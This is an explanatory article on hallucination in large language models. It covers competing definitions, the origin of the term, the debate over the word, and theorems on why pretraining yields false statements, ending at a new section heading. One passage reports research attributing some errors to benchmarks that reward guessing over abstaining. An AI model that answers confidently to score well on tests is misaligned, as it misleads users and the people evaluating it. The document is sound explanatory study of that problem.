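# Hallucination in Large Language Models: What It Is, What Causes It, and Why It Concerns Open Societies

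## What hallucination means, and the idea of seeing patterns that are not there

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is a plausible output, stated as fact, that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. The word applies mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot may cite a court decision that does not exist, or give the wrong date of birth for a real person. The sentence containing the error is usually fluent, and its wording does not distinguish it from the true sentences around it.

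Researchers have not agreed on a definition of hallucination, and some want to drop the word altogether. Part of the disagreement is about its causes. According to one popular account, a model that hallucinates "perceives" patterns that do not exist, as a person might see a face in a cloud. Evaluating that account requires some knowledge of how a language model produces text.

### How a language model produces text

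A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability goes to "Paris". Software then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* calls this auto-regressive generation, in which each prediction builds on the model's earlier output. If a wrong token gets in early, the model computes everything afterwards as a continuation of text that includes the error.

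Written out, the probability of a whole text is a product of these single steps, where the bar means "given":

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject the idea that this word-by-word procedure causes hallucination. Any probability distribution over texts can be broken down into such steps, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

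The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Each prediction incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to lower the average penalty. The penalty measures agreement with the text, so it favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* points out that the model picks up errors and outdated information from its training data along with knowledge, and that the data stop at a fixed cutoff date.

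A pretrained model continues documents, so it may well continue a question with more questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example dialogues, people's ratings and rewards. They can also use this stage to encourage abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". The model generates "I don't know" like any other string of tokens, when training has made it more probable than a specific answer. Tshilidzi Marwala therefore goes too far in writing, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, that such systems have no inherent mechanism for producing that answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors than its o4-mini on a test of short factual questions because it abstains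 more.

### Competing definitions

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, looked for an agreed definition of the term. They searched fourteen databases for work from January 2013 to October 2023, found 3,753 records and kept the 333 that defined it. They found no common definition. Even within machine translation, some researchers meant output that was fluent but irrelevant, while others meant output that was abnormal and unrelated to the input. The term has also broadened, and *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* lists disfluency, false confidence and ignored prompts among the faults it now covers.

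Blogs repeat the idea that hallucination means seeing patterns that are not there, like a face in a cloud. Ank's *What are AI hallucinations?*, which credits no source, says that a language model or an image-recognition system "perceives patterns or objects that are nonexistent", or that people cannot make out, and so creates outputs that are "nonsensical or altogether inaccurate". Definable's *What are AI hallucinations?* has nearly the same sentence. The wording is usually attributed to an explainer that IBM published in September 2023, *What are AI hallucinations?* by staff writer Chrystal R. China (2023). Since an update on 31 July 2026, that page has instead described outputs that "sound plausible but are factually wrong, irrelevant or entirely fabricated". Its footnotes still list a news article about a Meta model that was online for only three days. The blog text mentions that case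 and IBM's current text does not, so the wording seems likely to have come from IBM, though a leftover footnote is weak evidence.

The older sentence is not a very coherent definition. A pattern that people cannot perceive may still exist. LIMSWiki's encyclopedia article *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* describes the view of some researchers that an image classifier which labels a dog as a cat may be responding to tiny patterns that do occur in real pictures of cats. Two sentences after the definition, the blog text adds that hallucinated outputs sometimes "do not follow any identifiable pattern", which is nearly the opposite claim. "Nonsensical" is also a poor description of these errors, which are troublesome because they look right.

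Most current definitions compare the output with the world and make no claim about perception. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses almost the same phrase. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) quotes the Merriam-Webster definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response". Stanford HAI's *What are Hallucinations (in AI)?* adds that the system must present the falsehood as factual, which excludes fiction.

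Researchers who work on summaries and translations define hallucination differently, because their systems always start from a source text. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* quotes Ji and colleagues' standard definition: content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from this tradition. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* similarly distinguishes faithfulness hallucinations, which violate the instructions or the source, from factual ones, which contradict verifiable knowledge.

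An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding non-toxic glue to pizza sauce, an answer that came from a joke on Reddit. China classifies this as "contextual hallucination", in which a model departs from the material it should use, but the glue answer was wrong because it followed its source.

Other definitions use the training data as the standard. IBM's catalogue of AI risks, as of February 2025, describes hallucination as content that is inaccurate or untruthful with respect to the training data or the input. The cleanest version is the mathematical framework that *Innovation* (2026) adopts from Kalai and Vempala, which has a finite set of statements and a probability distribution over documents. A statement counts as a fact if it is in the support of that distribution, which roughly means that the documents could contain it. A model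 hallucinates if it gives any positive probability to a statement outside the support. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true.

"Confabulation" is the main alternative to "hallucination". In medicine it means filling gaps in memory with invented details, with no intent to deceive. NIST, the US standards institute, uses it in its guidance on generative AI to mean false content that a system states confidently. Farquhar and colleagues, whose usage the nuclear medicine paper reports, define it more narrowly, as output that is both incorrect and arbitrary, so that it changes between identical requests for irrelevant reasons such as the random seed. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Li and Du (2026) attribute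 the arbitrariness to the model answering when it lacks the knowledge to support any answer.

### One birthday under each definition

In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Nearly everyone would call these answers hallucinations, but whether similar answers count depends on the definition. For example, the model might invent a date that happens to be right, or copy a wrong date from a faulty web page. It might also add the correct birthday to a summary of a biography that doesn't give one.

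| Definition | Wrong date, invented | Right date, by luck | Wrong date, copied from a faulty page | Right date, added to a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceives nonexistent patterns (Ank) | Unclear: which pattern? | No | Unclear | No |
| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wrong, irrelevant or fabricated (China) | Yes | Yes, as fabricated | Yes | Yes, as contextual |
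| Absent from the training documents (*Innovation*) | Yes | Yes | No | Not if the documents contain it |
| Unfaithful to a provided source (Ji and colleagues) | Does not apply: no source | Does not apply | Does not apply | Yes |
| Confabulation, narrow sense (Farquhar and colleagues) | Yes, if the date changes between attempts | No | No | No |

A model that guesses strangers' birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries. Under a definition based on truth, that one answer is not a hallucination, although it had no better basis than the other 364. A definition based on the training documents would count it as one, but is harder to apply. Anyone can compare a date with a birth certificate, whereas hardly anyone outside the company can search a commercial model's training data. Kalai and colleagues note that if the training data contained no errors, every false output would also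 be unsupported by them. Real training data do contain errors, so a false output can have support there. Defining hallucination as output that is false *or* unsupported by the source it should rest on is less elegant than using a single test, but it covers both an invented birthday and a correct one that the source does not support.

### Lies, outdated facts and slips in reasoning

A liar believes one thing and says another in order to deceive. None of the definitions above requires a belief or an aim, and the DeepSeek answers show no sign of either, since a model hiding the true date would be unlikely to give three different false ones. Other cases are harder to distinguish from lying. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis* cites a finding that models can hallucinate with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. This is still not lying, because a model can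 have information without using it to mislead, but it means that the definition of hallucination cannot require ignorance.

An outdated fact was once true and had a source. If a model names as minister someone who left office after its training cutoff, the error can be traced to old documents and corrected with new ones. China therefore counts outdated facts as ordinary mistakes and reserves "hallucination" for fabricated content with no basis in real data. This distinction is sensible, although the phrase "plausible falsehood" on its own covers both kinds of error.

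Reasoning errors are the most disputed category. China puts subtle logical errors among the ordinary mistakes too, since they need not involve invented facts. But OpenAI used "hallucination" for "a model's logical mistakes" in a May 2023 description that LIMSWiki quotes. Medical researchers often include them as well. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports one study in which more than 64% of the identified hallucinations came from limits in reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The definition matters when comparing error rates, because a count that includes bad inferences will be much higher than one limited to invented facts. A reader can find a bad inference by following the steps, but has to search for an invented reference to discover that it doesn't exist.

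### From praise to complaint

In computing, "hallucination" was originally a positive term. LIMSWiki traces it to Eric Mjolsness's 1986 doctoral thesis, while Chris von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, traces it to work by Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade around 2000 on "hallucinating faces". Baker and Kanade wanted to turn small, blurry pictures of faces into sharp ones. Ordinary enlargement computes each new pixel by a fixed formula from the pixels around it, so it cannot add an eyelash that the original lacks. A system trained on many faces can add one, because faces usually have eyelashes there. Baker and Kanade wanted this added detail because face recognition needed high-resolution pictures, and often only poor ones were available.

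In machine translation the same ability was a defect, because neural systems sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the text they were translating. By 2017 Google researchers were calling these hallucinations. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy had used the verb "hallucinate" in a 2015 blog post about a small language model that generated an incorrect link for a citation. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations and defined them as "confident statements that are not true".

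The public began using the term "AI hallucination" after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Maleki and colleagues found that hardly any definitions of it existed outside computer science before then. A year later, general dictionaries had added the new sense of "hallucination".

Throughout this history, systems filled gaps with whatever usually goes there, and that operation changed less than people's judgment of it. Adding a typical eyelash to a blurred portrait does no harm unless someone uses the picture to identify a suspect, but giving a typical date as someone's birthday is an error.

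### The dispute over the word

The most common objection to the term is that a model has no senses. In medicine, a hallucination is an experience of something that is not there. Von Csefalvay calls it a category error to apply the term to language models, because they perceive nothing and so cannot misperceive. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues, cited by Maleki and colleagues, agree and add that the metaphor stigmatizes people with schizophrenia by tying their symptoms to faulty machines.

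Defenders of the word do not claim that models perceive. Kalai and colleagues concede that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience" but still use the term. Ji and colleagues defend it by analogy. A human hallucination feels real even though no appropriate stimulus caused it, much as a fabricated sentence reads like a grounded one. Computing has also borrowed "memory" and "virus" without lasting confusion. These arguments work for specialists but less well for a public that is unsure whether chatbots have minds, and they do not address the point about stigma.

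The proposed replacements for "hallucination" also have problems. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more exact metaphor would help researchers and the public understand these systems. "Confabulation" at least drops the reference to the senses, but it is also a clinical term, as Maleki and colleagues observe, and they prefer "fabrication". Von Csefalvay would rather say that the model is "just wrong". This is refreshingly plain, but it loses a useful distinction, since a mistyped digit and an invented court case are both wrong but need different checks.

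The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, whose argument LIMSWiki summarizes, propose the term "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's liar tracks the truth in order to hide it, while the bullshitter does not care what is true. On this view, language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs, so even their true statements are true by accident. The term partly fits pretraining, which rewards agreement with text. But it covers true and false outputs alike, so it doesn't give the errors a name of their own. "By accident" is also too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity carries signals about whether a statement is accurate, which would make such models unreliable but not random with respect to truth.

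The most practically important objection to the word concerns blame. Marwala, in the United Nations University article, argues that "hallucination" presents a predictable failure of design as a charming human quirk and so excuses companies from responsibility. Von Csefalvay makes a similar point by comparison with criminal law, which excuses people whose disorder kept them from knowing what they did. Using a word from pathology invites the same leniency towards a product. Companies' use of the term gives this argument some support. When Meta released Galactica, its model for scientific text, in November 2022, it warned that language models "are prone to hallucinate text", as if this were a fact of nature. But a great many people have learned from the word that fluent answers can be false, and they might not have learned this from a duller label. Neither Marwala nor von Csefalvay offers experiments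 on readers, which would be needed to test whether the word softens anyone's judgement of the companies.

### Missing, misleading and poorly represented patterns

Even without the verb "perceives", the old account is partly right, because language models work by patterns and their hallucinations involve them. But a pattern can fail in more than one way, and the remedy depends on how it fails.

Some hallucinations occur where there is no pattern to find. Nothing in a stranger's name or profession predicts their birthday, so a model that has not seen the date in training cannot work it out. The model has correctly learned that a date follows a phrase like "was born on", so it supplies an arbitrary one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. This is close to the reverse of seeing a face in a cloud, because the model has detected no regularity, real or false, between the person and the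 date. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, facts of this kind make a minimum rate of error unavoidable for pretrained models.

Other patterns are misleading because they hold in the training data but fail in the case at hand. China gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures that mostly show cats on light backgrounds and dogs on dark ones. The classifier learns to go by the background, and then labels a cat on a dark blanket as a dog. In text, most sentences that mention lead or feathers describe lead as heavy and feathers as light, and Kalai and colleagues note that some models go wrong when asked which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Popular misconceptions are also misleading patterns, since a false belief repeated on thousands of web pages is a regularity of the text. Another example is false familiarity, in which a model treats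 a name that appears often in its training data as a sign that it can answer questions about the person. Misleading patterns come closest to the old definition of hallucination as seeing patterns that are not there, but they do exist in the training data, and the error is applying them too widely.

A pattern may also be real and relevant but poorly represented, meaning that the model's design or training keeps it from capturing the pattern well. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Spelling is entirely regular, but the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, and has no direct access to the letters inside a token. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

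Trigram models, an older kind of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s, show the same fault in a simpler form. They predicted each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", as it would if the sentence began with "He". It therefore makes the same prediction for both sentences, whether "her mind" or "his mind", and if the two sentences are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. More text of the same kind would not help, because the model needs to take into account more of the preceding words.

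Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation, rather than missing patterns, could be to blame for false references to books and articles. Nobody can deduce a title from an author's name, but publications tend to appear many times in training data, including on authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so the information is often there. A neural network has to rebuild a title token by token from internal numbers that it also uses for every other title in its training data, whereas a database would return the stored title intact.

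## What mathematics shows about errors from training

Some false answers repeat errors in the training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the data contained no errors, pretraining would still lead a model to make false statements, as long as some facts follow no pattern. They published the proof as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, with the theorems renumbered.

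### Judging statements and producing them

The proof starts from an easier task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training data and half false ones picked at random, and sort them into valid and invalid. Nobody trains a language model for this, but any language model can do it, because it gives every statement a probability. One sets a threshold, accepts the statements above it and rejects the rest. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* version links a model's mistakes in this sorting to the false statements it generates:

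err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **V** and **E** are the valid statements and the errors. Together they make up a finite set of plausible statements, and |V| and |E| are their numbers. "I don't know" counts as valid.
- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates belongs to E.
- **err_iiv** ("is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly when it accepts only statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|. Valid statements enter the pile as often as they occur in the training text, and all errors are equally likely.
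- **δ** is |p̂(T) − p(T)|. Here T is the set of statements above the threshold, p̂(T) is the total probability the model gives them, and p(T) is their total probability in the distribution that the training text comes from.

The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. Each error the model accepts adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. The model also generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, so the error adds at least twice as much to err.

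When the model rejects valid statements, the total probability it gives to all rejected statements differs by δ from their total under the training distribution. The valid statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, since there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest of the probability that the model gives to rejected statements must belong to errors.

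The bound is almost exact for a birthday that never appears in the training data. If we leave out "I don't know", there are 365 possible statements, one valid and 364 false. A model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore rejects all of them, including the true date, which makes up half the pile, so err_iiv is 1/2. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

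Suppose the model always answers "I don't know", although the training text always gives the date. It makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because δ is now 1 and the lower bound on the error rate is negative. A model can therefore be free of errors, but only if its probabilities differ from those of the training text. Whether the theorem implies errors in real models depends on whether pretraining keeps δ small.

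### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to statements above the threshold, while the training distribution gives them 50%. Multiplying the model's probabilities for these statements by a factor s slightly below 1, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1, lowers the average penalty, −log p̂. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the penalty at s = 1 has size δ, here 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Whenever δ is not zero, such an adjustment would improve the model's predictions, so training to lower the penalty should make δ small if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

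This is a weak kind of calibration, because even a model that knows nothing and gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of 0. Kalai and colleagues compare this kind of calibration to checking a weather forecaster only on days when the forecast chance of rain was above some level, and asking whether, across all those days, it rained about as often as predicted.

There is some evidence that real models behave this way. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that uses rewards. But the plots come from four-option multiple-choice questions, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* acknowledges that calibration over freely generated statements is a different quantity.

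The change after reinforcement learning matters because the theorem applies to a model that matches its training text, and post-training can deliberately move a model away from that text. Kalai and colleagues think post-training should do this, and they attribute the remaining errors partly to tests that reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 contains err_iiv, which is hard to measure for a real model. For arbitrary facts, Theorem 3 replaces it with the singleton rate, sr, which can in principle be counted. The theorem assumes a set of questions, each with one correct answer chosen at random from a list, independently of the others. The training data contain answers to some of these questions and abstentions on others. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

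The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species that appear only once in the records, the chance that the next bird will be of a new species is about 5%. The estimate comes from treating each recorded bird as if it were the next one seen after the other 999. That bird would have been of a new species only if its species appears once in the records, which is true of 50 birds in 1,000.

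In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often the next question will be one that the training data never answered. For such questions the proof has a neat trick. Training cannot depend on an answer that the data do not contain, so one may imagine that chance picks the correct answer only after training has finished. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, its expected misclassification rate on that question is then one half. Twice the misclassification rate is therefore at least about equal to the share of unanswered questions, and that share is close to sr. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method gives

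err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and "min" selects the question with the fewest. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N allows for chance variation, and Kalai and colleagues derive its constants in the supplement to the *Nature* paper.

For birthdays, |E_c| is 364, so the second term is about 0.5%. If the singleton rate is 20% and there are a million training examples, the term with N is 11.8%, so the minimum error rate is about 7.7% before subtracting δ. With a hundred million examples, the minimum is about 18%. Theorem 3 also has an upper bound, based on a simple, perfectly calibrated learner that memorizes every date it has seen. On the other questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random.

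| Training examples | Term with N | Minimum error rate, before subtracting δ | Error rate of the simple learner, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none (below zero) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With enough data, the two bounds nearly meet at the singleton rate. The minimum rises with N only because the estimate becomes more precise while the singleton rate stays at 20%. In reality, more data might well change the singleton rate.

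The simple learner gets every singleton right, and its errors all concern people whose birthdays it never saw. The number of singletons only indicates how many such people there are, so the claim is not that models get the singletons wrong.

The singleton rate can also mislead because it divides by the number of training examples, not the number of facts. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a share of facts, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Suppose a million training examples consist of 200,000 people's birthdays that appear once and 100,000 that appear eight times each. The singleton rate is 20%, although two thirds of the people appear only once. The error rate also assumes that users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training data, so users who ask mostly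 about obscure people should expect more errors.

Where sr is zero, as it nearly is for the capitals of countries, the theorem sets no minimum error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong, and Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments largely agree with the predicted relationship.

### Why the theory struggles with invented references

References look like arbitrary facts, but few are singletons, because most publications are mentioned in many places. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala make an exception only for very recent works, so the singleton rate should be low and the minimum error rate close to zero. Chatbots are still notorious for inventing references. This is consistent with Theorem 3, because a low minimum doesn't limit how many errors a model makes, but the theorem doesn't explain this well-known kind of hallucination.

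Kalai and colleagues suspect poor representation instead, and they prove a theorem about poor models. If each question has exactly one valid answer among at least C choices, then err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt(G), where err is the model's error rate and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any model in a given family can reach. For trigram models choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", C is 2 and opt(G) is 1/2, so the error rate is at least one half. Kalai and colleagues give no value of opt(G) for modern networks and book titles, so poor representation remains a reasonable guess as the explanation for errors in references.

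Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer a more definite account based on limited memory. Their imaginary model has seen every true fact and may treat everything else as false, so it never faces an unknown. It only has to tell the facts from the non-facts, using a limited number of bits. Guo and Li assume that the facts follow no pattern and are very few compared with the plausible falsehoods. They prove that storing n facts takes about

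n × KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) bits

where μ_K and μ_N are the distributions of the model's confidence scores on facts and on non-facts, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

The formula becomes simple for a model that accepts every fact but also mistakenly accepts a fraction ε of the non-facts. Such a model needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for an ε of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%. Each halving of ε requires one more bit for every stored fact, and in this limiting case no finite memory brings ε to zero. Even a small ε can lead to many errors. If there are a million real titles and a trillion plausible ones, a model with an ε of 1% accepts about ten billion false titles.

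Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic penalty, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to all the facts, and giving each non-fact either no confidence or exactly as much as a fact. This is better than losing some facts or lowering its confidence in everything. But no confidence threshold can then remove the non-facts held with high confidence without removing the facts too. Guo and Li observed a tendency of this kind in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models that they tuned on invented ID numbers and on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

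This seems to explain invented references better than the singleton rate does, because it allows for errors about facts the model has seen many times. It also explains why a database should help even if it contains nothing beyond the training data, as Kalai and Vempala suggested earlier. But the theorem is about recognizing facts, and a chatbot asked for a reference has to compose one. Titles also have more structure than random strings. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for such facts may be far smaller than a model's size suggests, since language and reasoning take up the same space. How much is left for book titles is an open question.

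### New statements and calibration

Theorem 3 extends the result of Kalai and Vempala, which covered neither prompts nor abstention. Their standard example is a sentence about what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful even if it is often wrong, but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will state many falsehoods. If half of all such sentences appear exactly once in the training data, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of the ones it makes up. Kalai and Vempala had to define calibration over pieces of information because calibration over single tokens guarantees very little. Even trigram models, which mostly produced gibberish, were calibrated over single tokens.

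Das and Srivastava prove in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid hallucination, though the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, might suggest it is. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Calibration together with enough unseen facts implies innovation, and innovation implies hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. More data alone would not solve the problem. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training set grows, which left open whether a very large one might eliminate hallucination, but Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not weaken in this way.

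The result is limited because it assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That roughly holds for facts such as people's birthdays or what they ate for lunch, but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum that nobody has written down before.

### Breadth against validity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), drop the assumption that unseen statements are all alike. They ask whether an algorithm can learn from examples to say new things without error. In their model, a language is an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one from a known, possibly infinite, list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one. Strings in the language stand for valid statements, and all others count as hallucinations. The algorithm is never told when it makes a mistake.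 It succeeds if, from some point on, every new string it produces is valid.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied the harder task of identifying the language, and found that it is often impossible. For example, suppose the candidates are the numbers up to 1, the numbers up to 2 and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 10, an algorithm might guess "all whole numbers". If the truth is "up to 10", no further example will refute that guess. If the algorithm instead always guesses the smallest set that fits, it will never settle on the right answer when the truth is "all whole numbers".

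Producing valid strings is much easier than naming the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can do this for every countable list of candidates, meaning one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their algorithm moves to smaller and smaller candidate sets until it reaches one that lies entirely inside the true language. As a result, it may produce only a narrow part of what is valid, a drawback that *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) also describes.

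Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that a system often can't avoid errors without losing breadth, the ability to produce every valid string eventually. A program that only outputs "I am a language model" makes no errors, but it has no breadth. For any list of candidate languages on which Gold's naming task is impossible, no system that writes token by token can achieve both breadth and validity. If one could, we could identify the true language from its output range, and the naming task would be possible. Allowing the system to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help, at least if its range eventually stops changing.

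Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). Their later work and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extended the impossibility result beyond token-by-token systems, under a slightly different condition on the list.

Full breadth is a severe requirement, and later work has looked at partial breadth. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Kleinberg and Wei treat breadth as a matter of degree by measuring how densely the output fills the true language. Whether a generator can combine validity with high breadth then depends on the measure. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), validity is always compatible with essentially perfect breadth when breadth is measured from the start of a fixed list of all strings. When it is measured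 over stretches anywhere in the list, there are some collections of languages for which every valid generator leaves arbitrarily large stretches almost uncovered.

The conflict disappears if the algorithm also sees examples of invalid strings, labeled as such. It can then guess the first candidate on the list that fits all the examples, because some example will eventually rule out each wrong one. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which gives a model examples of what not to say. The analogy is loose because the proof needs labels that eventually cover every possible string, while human raters see only a tiny sample. The theorems also describe what happens eventually, and their constants depend on the unknown distribution, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for an actual chatbot.

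### The dispute over inevitability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the broadest claim. It treats a language model as a computable function from questions to answers, and the truth as another function, f, that gives each question exactly one correct answer. In the paper, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one question.

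The proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models, at all stages of training, as the rows of an endless table, and all possible questions as the columns. It then defines f so that its answer to the first question differs from the first model's, its answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong on at least one question. With a small change to the construction, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, whatever their design or training data.

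In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues accept the theorem but dispute its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still rarely make an error, if people rarely ask those questions. For example, if people ask question number n with probability 1/2ⁿ, a model that is wrong only on the questions after the twentieth is wrong about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, if the training data are good and plentiful enough and something is known about how long the inputs are.

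Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. The amount of data that Suzuki and colleagues require could therefore be impossible to obtain in practice for rare facts, even though no law of computation rules it out.

Kalavasis and colleagues object to Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination because it allows f to be any computable function, which makes impossibility easy to prove. For example, if a model has seen the start of a sequence of zeros and ones, and either digit may come next, it will sometimes predict the wrong one, but few people would call that a hallucination.

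Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had no training beyond pretraining. They give the example of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer the stored questions, work out sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate.

Xu and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but say that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world". The word "some" matters because they define the truth in their proof after the model is fixed. A calculator that outputs 11 for 3 + 8 is wrong only in a world where the correct answer is something else. They also concede that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult external knowledge,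 because such a model does not learn about f only from training examples.

The two sides therefore make different assumptions. Xu and colleagues require a single training procedure to learn any computable truth from examples alone and answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues hold the truth fixed and let the system choose which questions to answer. The second setting is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot, but it leaves open how useful an error-free system could be, since a database with a calculator would qualify and yet would not answer most of what people ask.

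A system that always abstains is never wrong, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many yes-or-no questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. In a formal theory of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, some statements have proofs, others have disproofs, and some have neither. Imamura applies a classical theorem to show that no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. Searching for a proof or a disproof would eventually settle any statement that has one, but the search would run forever on a statement that has neither. A system that always responds and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that can be proved or disproved.

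This limit applies only to sufficiently rich domains. In arithmetic with addition alone, a program can decide whether any statement is true, although Xu and colleagues point out that the time needed grows extremely fast with the statement's length. Birthdays are easier still, because any finite table of dates is computable. Nothing in computability theory prevents a system from looking up a birthday there and abstaining when the name is missing.

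## Experiments on how training data and scoring produce false answers

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial chatbot with one thing changed, so most researchers who study the causes of false answers train their own smaller models. They often use invented facts so that they know how many times each fact appeared in training and which answers are false.

### Rare facts and citation counts

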